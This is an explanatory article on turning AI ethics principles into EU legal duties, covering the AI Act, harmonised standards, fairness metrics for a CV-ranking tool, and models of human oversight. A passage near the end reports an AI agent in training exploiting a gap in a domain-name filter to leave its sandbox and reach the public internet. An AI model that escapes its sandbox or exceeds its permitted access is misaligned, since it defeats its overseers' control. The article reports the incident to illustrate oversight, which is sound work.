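# Turning AI ethics principles into law: human oversight, audits and certification

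## What does it take to turn an AI ethics principle into a legal duty?

AI ethics principles are short statements of the values that the makers and users of artificial intelligence should respect, such as fairness, transparency, privacy and human control. Governments, companies and expert groups have published many of them since the late 2010s. A principle names a goal but leaves open who has to act, what they have to do and how an outsider could tell whether they did it. Operationalisation means settling these questions, so that a broad principle becomes duties, measures and evidence that somebody can check.

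Suppose an employer gets 400 applications for one post. A program scores each CV against the job description, and a recruiter works down the ranked list until the interview slots are full, without opening most of the files. Almost everyone would agree that the program should be fair and that a human should stay in control of it, but statements of principle don't go into the details that determine whether a human is in control here.

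### What the principles say

The EU's best-known text dates from 8 April 2019, when the High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory panel that the European Commission had appointed, presented its guidelines. An earlier draft had drawn more than 500 comments. The group started from four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result. From these it derived seven requirements. In the summary that accompanies the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), they come to this:

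- Human agency and oversight: AI should help people make informed decisions, and people should oversee it, whether by approving each decision (human-in-the-loop), by monitoring and stepping in (human-on-the-loop) or by controlling whether anyone uses the system at all (human-in-command).
- Technical robustness and safety: systems should be accurate, reliable and secure, with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong.
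- Privacy and data governance: organisations should protect personal data and look after its quality.
- Transparency: people should know when they are dealing with an AI system and what its limits are, and should get explanations suited to them.
- Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness: developers should avoid unfair bias and make systems accessible to people with disabilities.
- Societal and environmental well-being: AI should benefit everyone, future generations included.
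- Accountability: somebody should answer for outcomes, auditors should be able to assess the algorithms and data, and people who suffer harm should have a way to seek redress.

Other international texts contain similar principles. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted five AI principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, has a recommendation with ten. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Examples of international principles* sets the EU, OECD and UNESCO lists side by side, and all three include transparency, fairness, safety and accountability. Human oversight has its own heading in the EU and UNESCO lists but not in the OECD's. However, *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, an article from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, traces the idea to the OECD document as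 well.

### The complaint about ethics washing

Companies agreed on the wording of AI ethics principles fairly easily, which critics attributed to "ethics washing", where a company adopts ethical language to look responsible, and perhaps to keep legislators away, while changing little about what it builds. Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019) made an early version of this argument in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*. They wrote that because nobody had agreed on what the standards were, AI ethics had become an "empty vessel" that anyone, including technology firms, could fill with the content they preferred. Industry self-regulation was the dominant approach, and firms objected to proposals for binding rules on the grounds that regulation stifles innovation. There was little discussion of enforcement. Yeung et al. did note that some large companies had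 begun to concede a need for law, including Microsoft on facial recognition.

Yeung and her co-authors also objected that the codes offered almost no way to decide between conflicting principles beyond asking an ethics expert. This objection gets less attention than their first and may be the better one. They wanted to build on human rights law instead, partly because courts have spent decades working out when one right may limit another.

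Checking whether a hiring tool marks down disabled applicants requires knowing which applicants have a disability, and the privacy principle weighs against collecting that information. None of the seven requirements settles this conflict, but legislation has. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amends the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to extend an existing permission to process sensitive personal data for detecting and correcting bias. The permission had covered companies that supply high-risk systems and now also covers organisations that use them. This exception applies only where the processing is strictly necessary, and is subject to strict safeguards.

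Defenders of the principles reply that non-binding texts prepared the way for binding law, and the AI Act gives this claim some support. In *Recital 27*, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's binding articles, the legislators name all seven requirements, describe them as non-binding, and encourage standards organisations to take them into account. Several clearly carried over into binding articles, including those on human oversight, data governance, transparency and robustness. But the legislators left societal and environmental well-being out of the requirements for high-risk systems and assigned it to voluntary codes.

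This seems a fair defence of the expert group's guidelines, which a public body commissioned and later drew on for legislation. It is a weaker defence of the company codes that Yeung and colleagues mostly had in mind. Binding duties have also been slow to follow. Those on the oversight of hiring tools begin in December 2027, more than eight and a half years after the guidelines came out. Until then, an employer can cite the principle and face no penalty under the AI Act for ignoring it.

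### The chain from principle to sanction

A principle needs six further things before anyone can enforce it. Each answers a practical question that the one before leaves open.

| Link | What it supplies | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | The value at stake | People follow rules without knowing what the rules are for, and cannot judge a case that the drafters did not foresee |
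| Legal duty | A named party who must act | Acting stays optional |
| Technical standard | A shared, detailed reading of the duty | Each company decides for itself how much is enough |
| Concrete measure | A change in the product or in how people work | The duty lives in a policy document |
| Evidence | Test results, records, logs | Nobody can tell later whether the measure existed or worked |
| Checker | A person or body that examines the evidence | The files sit unread |
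| Sanction | A cost for failing | The checker can complain and do little else |

The expert group's own follow-up had only some of the parts of a legal duty. After a pilot in the second half of 2019, the group published the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in July 2020, a checklist that developers and users of AI could use to see whether they met the seven requirements. The European Commission describes it as a self-assessment tool. The list suggests measures, and a completed copy provides some evidence. But no law required companies to complete it, no outside body read the answers, and companies that ignored it faced no penalty.

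The AI Act's weak spot is currently its technical standards. EU product law relies on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that the EU cites in its Official Journal. A company that follows one is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. A company may comply in another way, but it must then make its own case. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service last updated in October 2026, the Commission requested the standards for high-risk systems in May 2023. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems, came out in October 2026, and the rest were still in development. The Act therefore contains rules on human oversight, but the maker of a ranking tool does not yet have a harmonised standard that sets out how to meet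 them.

### The AI Act and its terms

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, three years after the Commission proposed it. It sorts AI systems by risk, banning some practices, placing its main duties on high-risk systems, imposing transparency rules on certain others, and leaving the rest largely alone. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have their own chapter. The Act is taking effect in stages. The first bans have applied since February 2025, the rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and most of the remaining provisions since August 2026. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the standards were late, and the high-risk duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts or toys.

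Under a transitional rule, systems on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A hiring tool that ranks applicants, launched in mid-2027 and barely changed after that, could stay outside those rules for years, at least when private employers use it. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design does not change.

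Most of the duties fall on the provider and the deployer, which the Act defines in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a software company sells a ranking tool to a supermarket chain, the software company is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A chain that builds its own tool and uses it under its own name is both. The applicants are neither, although the duties exist largely for their sake.

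The Act applies its main duties to high-risk systems, which are classed as such because of their use or the product they are part of. Recruitment is on the list of sensitive uses, and the European Commission reads the entry broadly. Its *Employment* guidance gives the example of a tool that scores applicants and returns something like a "top 5". The tool is high-risk even though recruiters may override it, because its scores are a primary input to the decision. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*, a law firm's note on the Commission's draft guidelines, warns employers that human involvement alone does not change the classification. Software that only schedules interviews is not high-risk, because scheduling is a narrow procedural task. Nor is a program that helps a candidate tailor a CV, because the candidate controls it and the employer never sees its advice.

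### Human oversight of a ranking tool, link by link

For the ranking tool, the principle is human agency and oversight, meaning that the software should help the recruiter decide and the recruiter should stay in charge of it. Under the Act's *Article 14*, the provider has a legal duty to design the tool so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The overseers must be able to understand its limits, interpret its scores, disregard or reverse a ranking, stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. The harmonised standard does not exist as of late 2026. Concrete measures might include a screen that shows why an applicant scored low, a control for moving that applicant up, and a workload that leaves the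 recruiter time to use them. The evidence would be the provider's technical documentation and logs of how recruiters used the tool, including how often they departed from its ranking. The provider checks the system first. A national market surveillance authority can examine it later, and under the 2026 amendments the bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can obtain the documentation through that authority. The heaviest fines in the Act's *Chapter XII*, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, are for banned practices. Breaches of provider and deployer duties fall in the next tier, which Steptoe's *What Are the Risks in Case of Non-Compliance* (2024), another law firm's guide, gives as €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher.

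Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets its legal requirements before anyone sells or uses it. For some products, it involves a notified body, an outside organisation that an EU state has designated for the purpose. Recruitment systems are classed as high-risk, but *Article 43*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, has their providers follow a procedure called internal control, with no notified body. *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, also reproduced by the firm, requires the provider to verify that its quality management system complies with the Act, examine its own technical documentation against the requirements, and confirm that its development process matches the documentation.

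Audits and certification are different, though people often use the words interchangeably. An audit is a structured, evidence-based examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria. A company's own staff, a hired firm or a regulator can carry one out, either before the system goes into use or years afterwards. Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. The provider of a ranking tool may pay for either, and a cautious employer may insist on seeing the results before signing a contract. But the Act's conformity procedure for hiring tools does not require an outside certificate. For these tools, the mandatory CE mark is the provider's own declaration about its product.

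## How is a principle broken down into requirements that can be checked?

A provider that signs its own declaration for a ranking tool needs something definite to check the tool against, and "fairness" is too vague. Someone has to narrow it down until two people examining the same tool would give roughly the same answer. Engineers and ethicists have developed several methods for this, which help a good deal until the last step, choosing a measure and a cut-off.

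### Values, criteria, indicators and observables

The most explicit method is a 2020 scheme from the AI Ethics Impact Group, a team of researchers led by VDE (the German association of electrical engineers) and the Bertelsmann Foundation. It has four levels. A value is the principle itself, and a criterion spells out what would count as respecting it. An indicator is something one can ask or measure to check whether a system meets the criterion, and the observables are the possible results, usually ranked from best to worst. VDE published a specification based on the scheme in 2022.

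For the ranking tool, fairness might pass through the levels as follows. The cut-offs are invented for the example.

| Level | Content for the ranking tool |
|---|---|
| Value | Fairness |
| Criterion | Suitable applicants have the same chance of reaching the shortlist, whether they are women or men |
| Indicator | The gap between the hit rates for women and men (the hit rate is the share of suitable applicants whom the tool selects) |
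| Observable | Grade A: a gap of at most 2 percentage points. Grade B: more than 2 and up to 5. Grade C: more than 5, or no measurement |

To find the grade, the provider could take 200 old applications and ask two experienced recruiters, who cannot see the tool's ranking, to judge which applicants were suitable. The provider would then run the tool on the same files and count how many of the suitable women and suitable men reach the shortlist. An outsider with access to the files could repeat the count.

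Each step from a principle to a checkable requirement leaves something out. The criterion above covers sex but not age, disability or ethnic origin, which would need their own rows. It also applies only to the shortlist, not to the job advert, whose wording may have put some people off applying. A buyer who sees only the resulting A grade will not know what was left out.

The scheme also allows indicators that have little to do with results. In the group's own example for transparency, one indicator is whether the developer documents where its data came from, and the observables range from full logging to none. Paperwork of this kind is easy to check, which makes it tempting to fill a scheme with it, even though a provider could keep perfect records of a biased dataset.

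The group proposed a label with a separate grade for each of six values, like the energy label on a fridge, so that a good grade for privacy could not hide a poor one for fairness. The grades alone don't show whether a system is good enough for a particular use, so the group also suggested classifying each use by how much harm it could do and how far people depend on the decision. A regulator or buyer could then accept a C for a music recommender but require an A for a hiring tool.

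### A checklist and a design process

In the fairness section of the EU expert group's checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), developers have to consider whether they use a definition of fairness, looked at other definitions first, consulted the affected communities, and have metrics to test the definition they chose. These are good questions, and a small company can work through them in a few days. But the list doesn't define fairness or set a passing score, so two providers with incompatible ideas of fairness could both answer yes to every question.

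IEEE 7000, which the international engineering association IEEE published in 2021, starts earlier, before there is a product to assess. A team that follows it for a ranking tool would go through roughly these steps:

1. Describe how and where employers will use the tool, and who will feel the effects, including applicants who never learn that it exists.
2. Draw out the values at stake by looking at the tool through several ethical theories. Utilitarianism directs attention to the consequences for everyone, duty ethics to what the employer owes each applicant, and virtue ethics to the habits that the tool encourages in recruiters. The team should also consider the ethical traditions of the place where employers will use it.
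3. Rank these values and turn the important ones into requirements. One might be that a career break alone must not lower an applicant's rank.
4. Work out what could cause the tool to breach each requirement, and design controls against it.
5. Record the reasoning throughout, so that others can follow it.

To test the requirement about career breaks, the team feeds the tool pairs of CVs that are identical except for a two-year gap and compares their ranks. This improves on a checklist because the test follows from a harm that somebody considered in context. But another conscientious team might never have thought of career breaks, or might have ranked them low, and still have followed the standard just as faithfully. Compliance with IEEE 7000 is therefore evidence of a careful process, while graded observables are more useful to a buyer comparing two finished tools.

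### Two groups of a hundred applicants

None of these methods determines which measure of fairness to use, and the choice makes a large difference. Suppose that 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply for jobs. In group A, 50 are suitable, and in group B, 20 are. The tool selects 50 people from group A and 20 from group B, and 80% of the people selected from each group are suitable.

| Measure | Group A | Group B | Equal? |
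|---|---|---|---|
| Precision: suitable people among those selected ("predictive parity") | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | Yes |
| Hit rate: selected people among the suitable ("equal opportunity") | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | Yes |
| False positive rate: selected people among the unsuitable | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | No |
| Hit rate and false positive rate together ("equalised odds") | 80% and 20% | 80% and 5% | No |
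| Selection rate: selected people among all applicants ("demographic parity") | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | No |
| Suitable people among those rejected | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | No |

The provider can truthfully advertise that its tool is equally precise for both groups and equally good at finding suitable people in each. A critic can also truthfully reply that an unsuitable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B.

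Better engineering will not remove the conflict, short of a tool that makes no false selections at all. Write p for the share of a group that is suitable. The tool selects a share of the group equal to p × hit rate who are suitable, and precision then fixes how many unsuitable people come with them. Dividing these by the unsuitable share of the group, 1 − p, gives

false positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × hit rate

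The false positive rate is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%, for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%, for group B. If both groups have the same precision and hit rate but different values of p, their false positive rates must differ, unless precision is perfect or the tool finds nobody suitable. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017, in work on software that predicts whether offenders will reoffend.

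An employer can fix any one of the gaps, but each fix has a drawback. It could equalise the false positive rates by taking another 12 unsuitable people from group B, but then half of the 32 people selected from that group would be unsuitable. If it equalised the selection rates by taking 35 people from each group, at least 15 suitable people from group A would miss out, and at least 15 of those selected from group B would be unsuitable, because that group has only 20 suitable people.

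This makes equal hit rates seem sensible if the figures of 50 and 20 can be trusted, but such figures often come from managers' past judgements. If 40 people in group B were in fact suitable and the managers recognised only half of them, a tool that selects 20 people from the group can find at most 20 of the 40. Its true hit rate is then at most 50%, while the provider's test still gives 80%. The main argument for using the selection rate is that it does not depend on anyone's judgement of who is suitable. The argument against it is that a group may really contain fewer people with, say, a nursing licence, and an employer who needs nurses cannot ignore this.

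Equal hit rates seem the better starting point where there is independent evidence of suitability, such as a licence or a work test. Where "suitable" means little more than being liked by a past manager, the selection rate deserves more weight. Choosing between them is a judgement about who should be harmed by mistakes, which more data can't settle even if it corrects the 50 and the 20.

### The seven requirements in the AI Act

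The AI Act doesn't settle how to break a principle down into requirements that can be checked. Articles 9 to 15 set out what a high-risk system itself must meet, and most of the expert group's seven requirements have at least a partial counterpart there. Risk management under Article 9 is relevant to all of them, since providers have to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

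| Requirement of 2019 | Counterpart in Articles 9 to 15 | What these articles leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Article 14, human oversight | Most of "agency", meaning the applicant's own ability to make informed choices |
| Technical robustness and safety | Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Article 10, data governance | Privacy in general, which EU data protection law covers |
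| Transparency | Article 13, information for deployers, and Article 12, logs | Information for applicants, which comes under other articles |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Article 10, examination of data for bias and measures against it | Any measure or threshold of fairness, and diverse design teams |
| Societal and environmental well-being | None | All of it |
| Accountability | Article 11, technical documentation, and Article 12, logs | Redress for people who suffer harm |

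Binding rules elsewhere in the AI Act cover some of the gaps. Article 16 requires providers to ensure accessibility, and later articles let people complain to an authority or, in some cases, demand an explanation of a decision. Article 95 leaves diverse design teams and the involvement of affected groups to voluntary codes.

Of the seven principles, only well-being has no binding counterpart for high-risk systems. The Act does require providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, but this requirement is taking time to work. European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, pressed the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims on energy data when she closed an inquiry into the subject in October 2026 (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data*, 2026).

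On fairness, Article 10 requires the provider to look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take suitable measures against them. A lawyer could argue that the tool in the example passes or that it fails. The Act relies on technical standards to supply the detail here.

### How a standard gains legal force

Since 1985, EU legislators have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards. CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards institutes, are responsible for drafting the AI standards. They set up a joint committee called JTC 21 in June 2021.

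In its reply to an Ombudsman inquiry in February 2026, the European Commission described how a standard gains legal effect. The Commission sends a request, and the standards bodies draft a text. The Commission then assesses the text and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal. Only this citation gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. The presumption covers only what the standard covers, so a provider who follows a standard on logging is not presumed to meet the requirements on bias. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* also contains this limit.

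The presumption is very valuable to a provider because a sceptical authority has to find a reason why the accepted method was not enough.

So far the Commission has cited one standard under the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers quality management systems. These are the procedures and responsibilities by which an organisation keeps its products within the rules. Article 17 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. CEN and CENELEC approved the text in June 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and published it in July. The reference in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. That was almost three and a half years after the Commission's original request. The Commission had rejected an existing international management standard,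 ISO/IEC 42001, for this purpose because it is based on a different idea of risk.

EN 18286 changes less for the ranking tool than CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* suggests when it says that the standard "changes everything". The draft released for public comment, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), requires a provider to identify the applicable legal requirements, write a compliance strategy, assign responsibilities, manage data and suppliers, control changes to the system, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents. In the draft, quality means compliance with the AI Act, whereas in the general quality standard ISO 9001 it includes what customers expect.

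An inspector can check these duties by asking for the strategy, the name of the person responsible and the minutes of the last review. However, the draft leaves the provider to set its own measurable "quality objectives" in line with the law. The provider of the ranking tool could set equal hit rates as an objective, follow excellent procedures to pursue it, and still have the gap between 20% and 5%. An annex on consulting people about fundamental rights is labelled "informative", meaning it offers guidance but adds no requirements.

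### The standards that are still missing

According to The European Files, a policy magazine, the Commission's request of May 2023 covered ten areas. Quality management is the only one with a harmonised standard so far.

The rest were still drafts in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), an inventory by Luxembourg's standards office. Separate drafts cover risk management, logging, transparency, human oversight, cybersecurity, dataset quality and conformity assessment. The draft on "concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias" matters most for the two groups of applicants. Another deals with environmental impact, so the principle that legislators left voluntary may at least get an agreed method of measurement.

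In April 2025, the EU standards bodies acknowledged that their work on the AI Act was already behind schedule and said they expected to finish in 2026 (Kroet, 2025, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*). About a dozen Commission officials had reviewed all the drafts two months earlier and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

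CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* describes emergency measures that the two bodies' boards adopted in October 2025. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, when outsiders can comment, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote. They would address the comments in the next version. They aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

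If the standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write its own "common specifications". In February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance to fill the gaps.

### Are private bodies making political choices?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying in Brussels, objected in questions to the European Commission that outsiders could see neither minutes of the committee's meetings nor a list of participants. The Commission replied in January 2025 (*Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)*, 2025). In July 2025 the group complained to the Ombudsman, arguing that a few large companies dominate the work. It wanted the committee to publish its minutes, working documents and the experts' affiliations, and wanted consultants to name their clients. The Commission has similar rules for its own expert groups.

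The legal case for public access to finished standards is fairly strong, but the case for access to drafts is unsettled. The EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), and found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024). But the Court did not decide whether the public has a right to agendas, minutes and participant lists. Anjinho pointed this out in a letter to the Commission's president, published as the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026).

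The European Commission answered that drafts have no legal effect until it cites them, and that releasing preparatory papers would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Seven of its officials observe the committee and advise on the law, but do not write the standards. It said that conflict-of-interest rules like those for expert groups would shut out companies that make AI systems, and with them much of the technical knowledge. It also cited a 2025 survey in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts.

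That last figure deserves some caution. The Commission admits that it has no official statistics on who takes part, and the membership list omits professional affiliations, so outsiders cannot check the survey. "Independent" may also include consultants with clients in the industry, and the complainant wanted to know whether it did. The make-up of the working groups is better evidence against the idea that big technology firms run the committee. An organisation for small businesses leads the group responsible for the quality management standard, the European trade union confederation leads the group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every group. The environmental organisation ECOS mostly monitors the work, according to the Commission.

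The standards bodies responded in an annex to the same reply, nine months before the Ombudsman's decision. Their internal rules restrict working documents to participating organisations. They stressed that any interested party can comment in the public enquiry through the national institutes, and that a formal vote follows. They had also done more than usual to keep people informed about AI, with a website, a LinkedIn group and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers. The emergency measures weaken this defence because, when a standard is published without a formal vote, a comment in the enquiry may change nothing until the next edition, and the first edition can already carry a presumption of conformity.

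According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), Anjinho decided on 25 November 2026 that there had been no maladministration, and accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and meaningfully reviews their work before approving it. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make their procedures more transparent, and added several suggestions. Her office announced the request two days later in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The request is addressed to the Commission, and the standards bodies do not have to act on it.

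In October 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs European standards. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a group that promotes open-source software. Adach listed new transparency and inclusivity requirements among its main elements. The proposal is also meant to speed up the work and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Speed and wider participation may be hard to combine, given what the standards bodies did to speed up the AI drafts.

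The objection is weak against a standard for log files or against EN 18286, which mostly requires providers to get organised. It is much stronger against a standard for bias. The Commission's criteria for a harmonised standard include that it should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible. A bias standard that fixed one measure and one threshold would do well on both, but the committee would have decided which applicants are harmed by the tool's mistakes. The Commission could not correct this in its review, because it compares the standard with the Act, and the Act names no measure. The European Parliament and the member states can object to a standard after its citation, but they would also have no measure in the Act to compare it with.

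As a middle course, the standard could require every provider to report precision, hit rates, false positive rates and selection rates for each group, calculated in a prescribed way, and to explain why it chose to equalise a particular measure. The numbers would be reproducible, and an authority or a court could question a named company about its choice.

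## How do human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command oversight differ?

Published selection rates help applicants only if someone reads them and has the power to act. The three models of human oversight give this power to different people at different moments. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each decision. With a human on the loop, someone monitors the system and can step in. With a human in command, someone decides whether, when and how people use the system.

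### Where the terms come from

Engineers were classifying how people and machines divide work long before AI ethics became a subject. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published an influential version of a ten-level scale. It runs from level 1, where the person does everything, to level 10, where the computer acts alone and ignores the person. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6, it carries out the suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a limited time.

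The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" have long been used in the debate on autonomous weapons. A human is in the loop if the weapon fires only on an operator's command, and on the loop if it fires unless an operator stops it. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the difference is directly relevant to whether a use of force is lawful.

Human-in-command entered EU policy through *Artificial Intelligence*, an opinion of 31 May 2017 from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an advisory body of employers, trade unions and other civil society groups. Catelijne Muller, who drafted the opinion, explained in the EESC's *Artificial Intelligence* press release that human-in-command means people keep technical control of AI and also decide "if, when and how AI is used in our daily lives", including which jobs, care and medical decisions to hand over to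 it. On this view, a society could keep AI out of nursing homes even if all its outputs were accurate.

The EU's expert group adopted all three terms in its 2019 guidelines. It defined human-in-the-loop as a person being able to intervene in every decision cycle, but said that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. Human-on-the-loop meant that people could intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. Human-in-command meant that people could oversee the system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and decide when and how to use it.

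These definitions overlap. The group listed the ability to override a system's decision under human-in-command, but a person on the loop has that ability too. The word "capability" also leaves unclear whether a person is required to intervene or only allowed to.

### Gates and switches

Kevin Baum, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Johann Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, distinguish in-the-loop from on-the-loop oversight by the person's causal role in the decision. In their account, a person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its decision by default, that is, when nobody outside the process intervenes, but the person could step in to prevent, change or override it.

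The line between requiring approval and allowing a veto falls between levels 5 and 6 of the engineers' scale. Suppose the employer in the example has 20 interview slots, and on Thursday afternoon the ranking tool prepares rejection emails for the other 380 applicants. If approval is required, the emails wait until the recruiter clicks, whereas with a veto window they go out at noon on Friday unless the recruiter cancels them. If the recruiter is off sick on Friday, the applicants hear nothing under the approval requirement, but under the veto window all 380 get a rejection that no human has looked at.

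An approval step can still be worthless as a safeguard. A recruiter who clicks "approve" 380 times without reading is in the loop by this definition, because the emails could not go out without the clicks. Baum and Laux therefore reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor the process and intervene so as to substantially reduce the risks. An attentive person on the loop can meet this test even when nothing needs correcting, because that person would have stopped a faulty output.

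Baum and Laux go further and argue that oversight is inherently a switch, since a person whose action the process needs is part of it and cannot view it from outside. This is a persuasive warning about recruiters who check their own work, but it seems too strict as a definition. Article 14 of the AI Act, titled "Human oversight", includes a gate, since it requires two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it. Baum and Laux do accept that one person can hold both roles, and they treat the conflict between the roles as a design problem.

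The type of oversight also depends on the decision. In one example, a self-driving car changes lanes only when the driver confirms, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car reroutes around traffic unless the driver objects, so the driver is on the loop for route changes. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to intervene, although someone may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

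The recruiter who works down a ranked list is in a similarly mixed position. Nobody gets an interview unless the recruiter picks them, but the applicant in 380th place stays there unless the recruiter scrolls down and opens the file. An employer can truthfully claim that a human chose everyone who was interviewed, even if no human ever saw the 380th application.

### Before, during and after the decision

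People on the loop can step in at different times, and Baum and Laux distinguish three modes.

- **Synchronous:** the person can intervene before an output takes effect. Usually this means watching in real time, but the delay itself doesn't matter. A recruiter who reviews Thursday's batch on Friday morning, before the emails go out, still counts.
- **Asynchronous:** the person reviews what the system has already done, for example in weekly logs. This is too late for the decisions in the logs, but the person can have the tool adjusted before the next vacancy.
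- **Anticipatory:** the person sets limits before the system runs. A chain might rule that the tool may never reject anyone whose CV it could not fully read.

Anticipatory control closely resembles ordinary design, but Baum and Laux distinguish the two by asking whether somebody sets the limits for a particular live use and can revise them after seeing the results. A choice that nobody can revisit during the system's life counts only as design.

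Only synchronous oversight can change the outcome of the decision at hand. If a recruiter cancels one rejection on Friday morning, that applicant's interview depends on the recruiter's action, just as it would depend on the recruiter's approval at a gate. The cancellation does not affect the 379 emails that go out as planned.

### Authority over the whole system

Baum and Laux's scheme describes where a person stands in a decision process, so it has no place for human-in-command oversight, which is about whether the process should exist. A recruiter can overrule a ranking, but can't cancel the contract with the software company, forbid the tool for apprenticeships or tell every branch to go back to reading CVs. The board or the head of human resources can do all of this without ever seeing an application.

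*Human oversight of AI systems*, an In Principle article by a lawyer at the Polish firm Wardyński & Partners, gives the example of a system that decides on pay rises. Someone in command would check only whether the overall results stay within a set level of parity, without looking at individual rises.

The power to switch a system off can exist only on paper. If a supermarket chain has let most of its recruiters go and cannot fill its vacancies without the tool, its board will hesitate to switch it off whatever the figures show. To be in command, the chain needs a contract that allows suspension, a named person with the authority to order it, and another way to hire people in the meantime.

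OpenAI used this kind of authority voluntarily in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September, an AI agent that it was training on search tasks reached the public internet, although the company had meant to confine it to a stored copy of the web. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the agent had found a gap in the domain-name filter and used it to access a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested the system further.

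Someone watching that one run could have stopped it, but pausing the others, in which nothing had visibly gone wrong, required authority over the whole programme. The company later resumed training with tighter security and no internet access for frontier models, according to the US news site KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. OpenAI both set the conditions for resuming and decided whether it had met them, which is the weakness of a voluntary pause.

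OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, also published on 28 September, argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). At present, a run at the organisation continues unless somebody in charge stops it. The proposal would require somebody to make the case for continuing first.

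### The ranking tool under each model

| | In the loop | On the loop | In command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The recruiter | The recruiter or a monitoring team | The head of human resources or the board |
| When | Before every invitation and rejection | During a one-day hold before messages go out, or in a weekly review | Before the purchase, at regular reviews and after a serious incident |
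| What they see | One CV with its score and the reasons for it | The ranked list, with doubtful cases flagged | Selection rates for each group, complaints and test results |
| What they can stop | That decision | A message, a batch or the running tool | All use of the tool in every branch |
| What they miss | Patterns across many applicants | Mistakes that nothing flags | Mistakes about one person |

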